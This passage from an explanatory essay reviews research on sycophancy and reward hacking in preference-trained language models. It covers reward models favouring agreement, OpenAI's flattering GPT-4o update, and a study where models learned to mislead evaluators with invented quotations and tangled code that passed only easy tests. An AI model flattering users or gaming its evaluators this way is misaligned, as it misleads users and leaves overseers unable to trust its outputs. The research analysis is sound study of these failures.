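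Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's responses. They also show that counting how often agreement wins isn't enough to predict the outcome. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the labels in nine out of ten kinds of pair and 1% in the tenth. The average reward gap still slightly favours correction, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns a 99% loss rate into a gap of 4.6 points and a 60% win rate into a gap of 0.4.

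They then took many prompts that contained a false belief and had a model write 64 responses to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

This may explain a puzzling result in the 2023 study. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated users' errors less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, this kind of sycophancy became more common, as did feedback tailored to the user's taste. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so preference labels can't have been the only cause.

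Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, narrowed the claim further. Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user's claim is valid, so the Meta team had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

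| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early dataset | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no general preference for flattery, and the differences between datasets support this. But the overall gaps are small only before optimisation. The researchers also warn that a reward model could learn to reward agreement from examples where the claim is valid, and then reward it when the claim is false.

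The researchers found two other sources of sycophancy. When an AI judge's rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness, a small model trained on its scores agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a rubric that played those values down. They had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Placing a profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any training.

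The failure is nevertheless "shown in language-model feedback", both in the labels and in trained models. Lambert leaves open whether people should judge responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues expect that doing so would increase sycophancy, because a person who wrote a misconception into a prompt probably believes it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

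OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI released the update without a specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its general behaviour tests looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' opinion and later called this "the wrong call".

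OpenAI couldn't detect the problem from the trial users' approval because the training had relied on the same kind of approval. Its test had much the same blind spot as its training data, as happened with the people who photographed spice jars for both training and testing. The experts helped because they judged something other than whether they liked the answer.

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But the explanation fits studies described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which users rated sycophantic responses as better and trusted sycophantic models more.

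Approval from AI judges can mislead, just as approval from users can. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit to compare AI models' preferences with those of the people who vote there. When asked to write answers that would attract more votes, the models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, but the answers that actually attracted votes stood out more for emotion and style. Four AI judges were also poor at ranking real answers by popularity, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

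In a separate test, 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones and said which they would like or endorse. They preferred the AI answer in 60% of comparisons, although they thought it looked more human in only 7%. Nobody posted the AI answers on the platforms or asked annotators to predict votes, so the test doesn't show that annotators and voters disagree. A popular answer also isn't necessarily a good one. Training on the AI judges' scores would probably make answers more explanatory, and training on votes would probably make them more emotional, but neither would necessarily make them more accurate.

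### Convincing people of wrong answers

A model can also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it.

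The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, using two reward models for the stories. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but people approved of the output more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
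|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One program passed all the tests a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before, so they weren't being lazy. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

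A 2026 re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original training code. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, so the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the stories at all, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. In the re-analysis's own run of the original code, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

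They then repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions were also cut short in about a third of cases.

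The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training. But it shows what can happen when neither a model nor its judge has enough information to find the right answer, so the model can earn more reward only by sounding right. An annotator with ten minutes to check a long proof is in a similar position, even if no developer would cut the stories on purpose. The failure counts as "shown in language-model feedback" because real people accepted more wrong answers, though the size of the effect is probably inflated.

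### Learners that exploit their teachers

Most learners in the teaching studies couldn't exploit their teacher's mistakes. If a Crayons user painted part of the background as skin, the classifier mislabelled similar pixels, but it couldn't produce new photographs that the user would misjudge. A reinforcement learner can exploit mistakes because its own behaviour determines what the teacher sees next. The virtual dogs that walked up and down the path collecting praise had found a flaw in their trainers' feedback, even though they had only a small grid to explore. A language model can write almost anything, so it has many more ways to find such flaws.

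Suppose annotators judge well, except that they always prefer a response containing an invented quotation, and only one response in 1,000 contains one. An audit of randomly chosen responses would rarely reveal this weakness. If the developer keeps the response the annotators prefer out of 16, 1.6% of the final answers will contain an invented quotation. If it keeps the one they prefer out of 1,000, 63% will. Stronger optimisation raises the share, even though the annotators are as accurate as before, because they are choosing from larger sets that are more likely to include an invented quotation.

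Studies of teachers can identify the mistakes people make and measure how often they make them on ordinary material. The main limit on what these studies can predict is that they don't show how often a heavily optimised model will produce the responses people misjudge, so they may badly understate the harm done by a rare mistake.

Developers can optimise less, either by stopping training early or by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect. Developers can also collect new labels on the trained model's responses. These labels will teach the reward model to score an invented quotation lower if people can see that it is invented, but will reinforce the reward model's mistake if the quotation fools them too.

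### Useful models from imperfect labels

Despite these problems, preference training has worked with labels of very mixed quality. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators of its early dataset only 63% of the time, yet the company used those labels to help train Claude 2's reward model. Sharma and colleagues note that people rate models more highly after RLHF, but those ratings could share the annotators' biases. The rise from 49% to 72% on story questions, which came from a reward model trained on human preferences, is better evidence because the questions had known answers.

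Reward models also tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels in a training set with random ones and measured how often the resulting reward model picked the better response on a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 76% with half and 72% with three-quarters. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels reverses only about a quarter of them.

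Biased labels can also be useful if they favour the truth more often than not. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions, then used Claude 2's reward model to choose the highest-rated of 4,096 responses. This made the chosen responses more truthful overall. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the researchers used a perfect judge of truthfulness.
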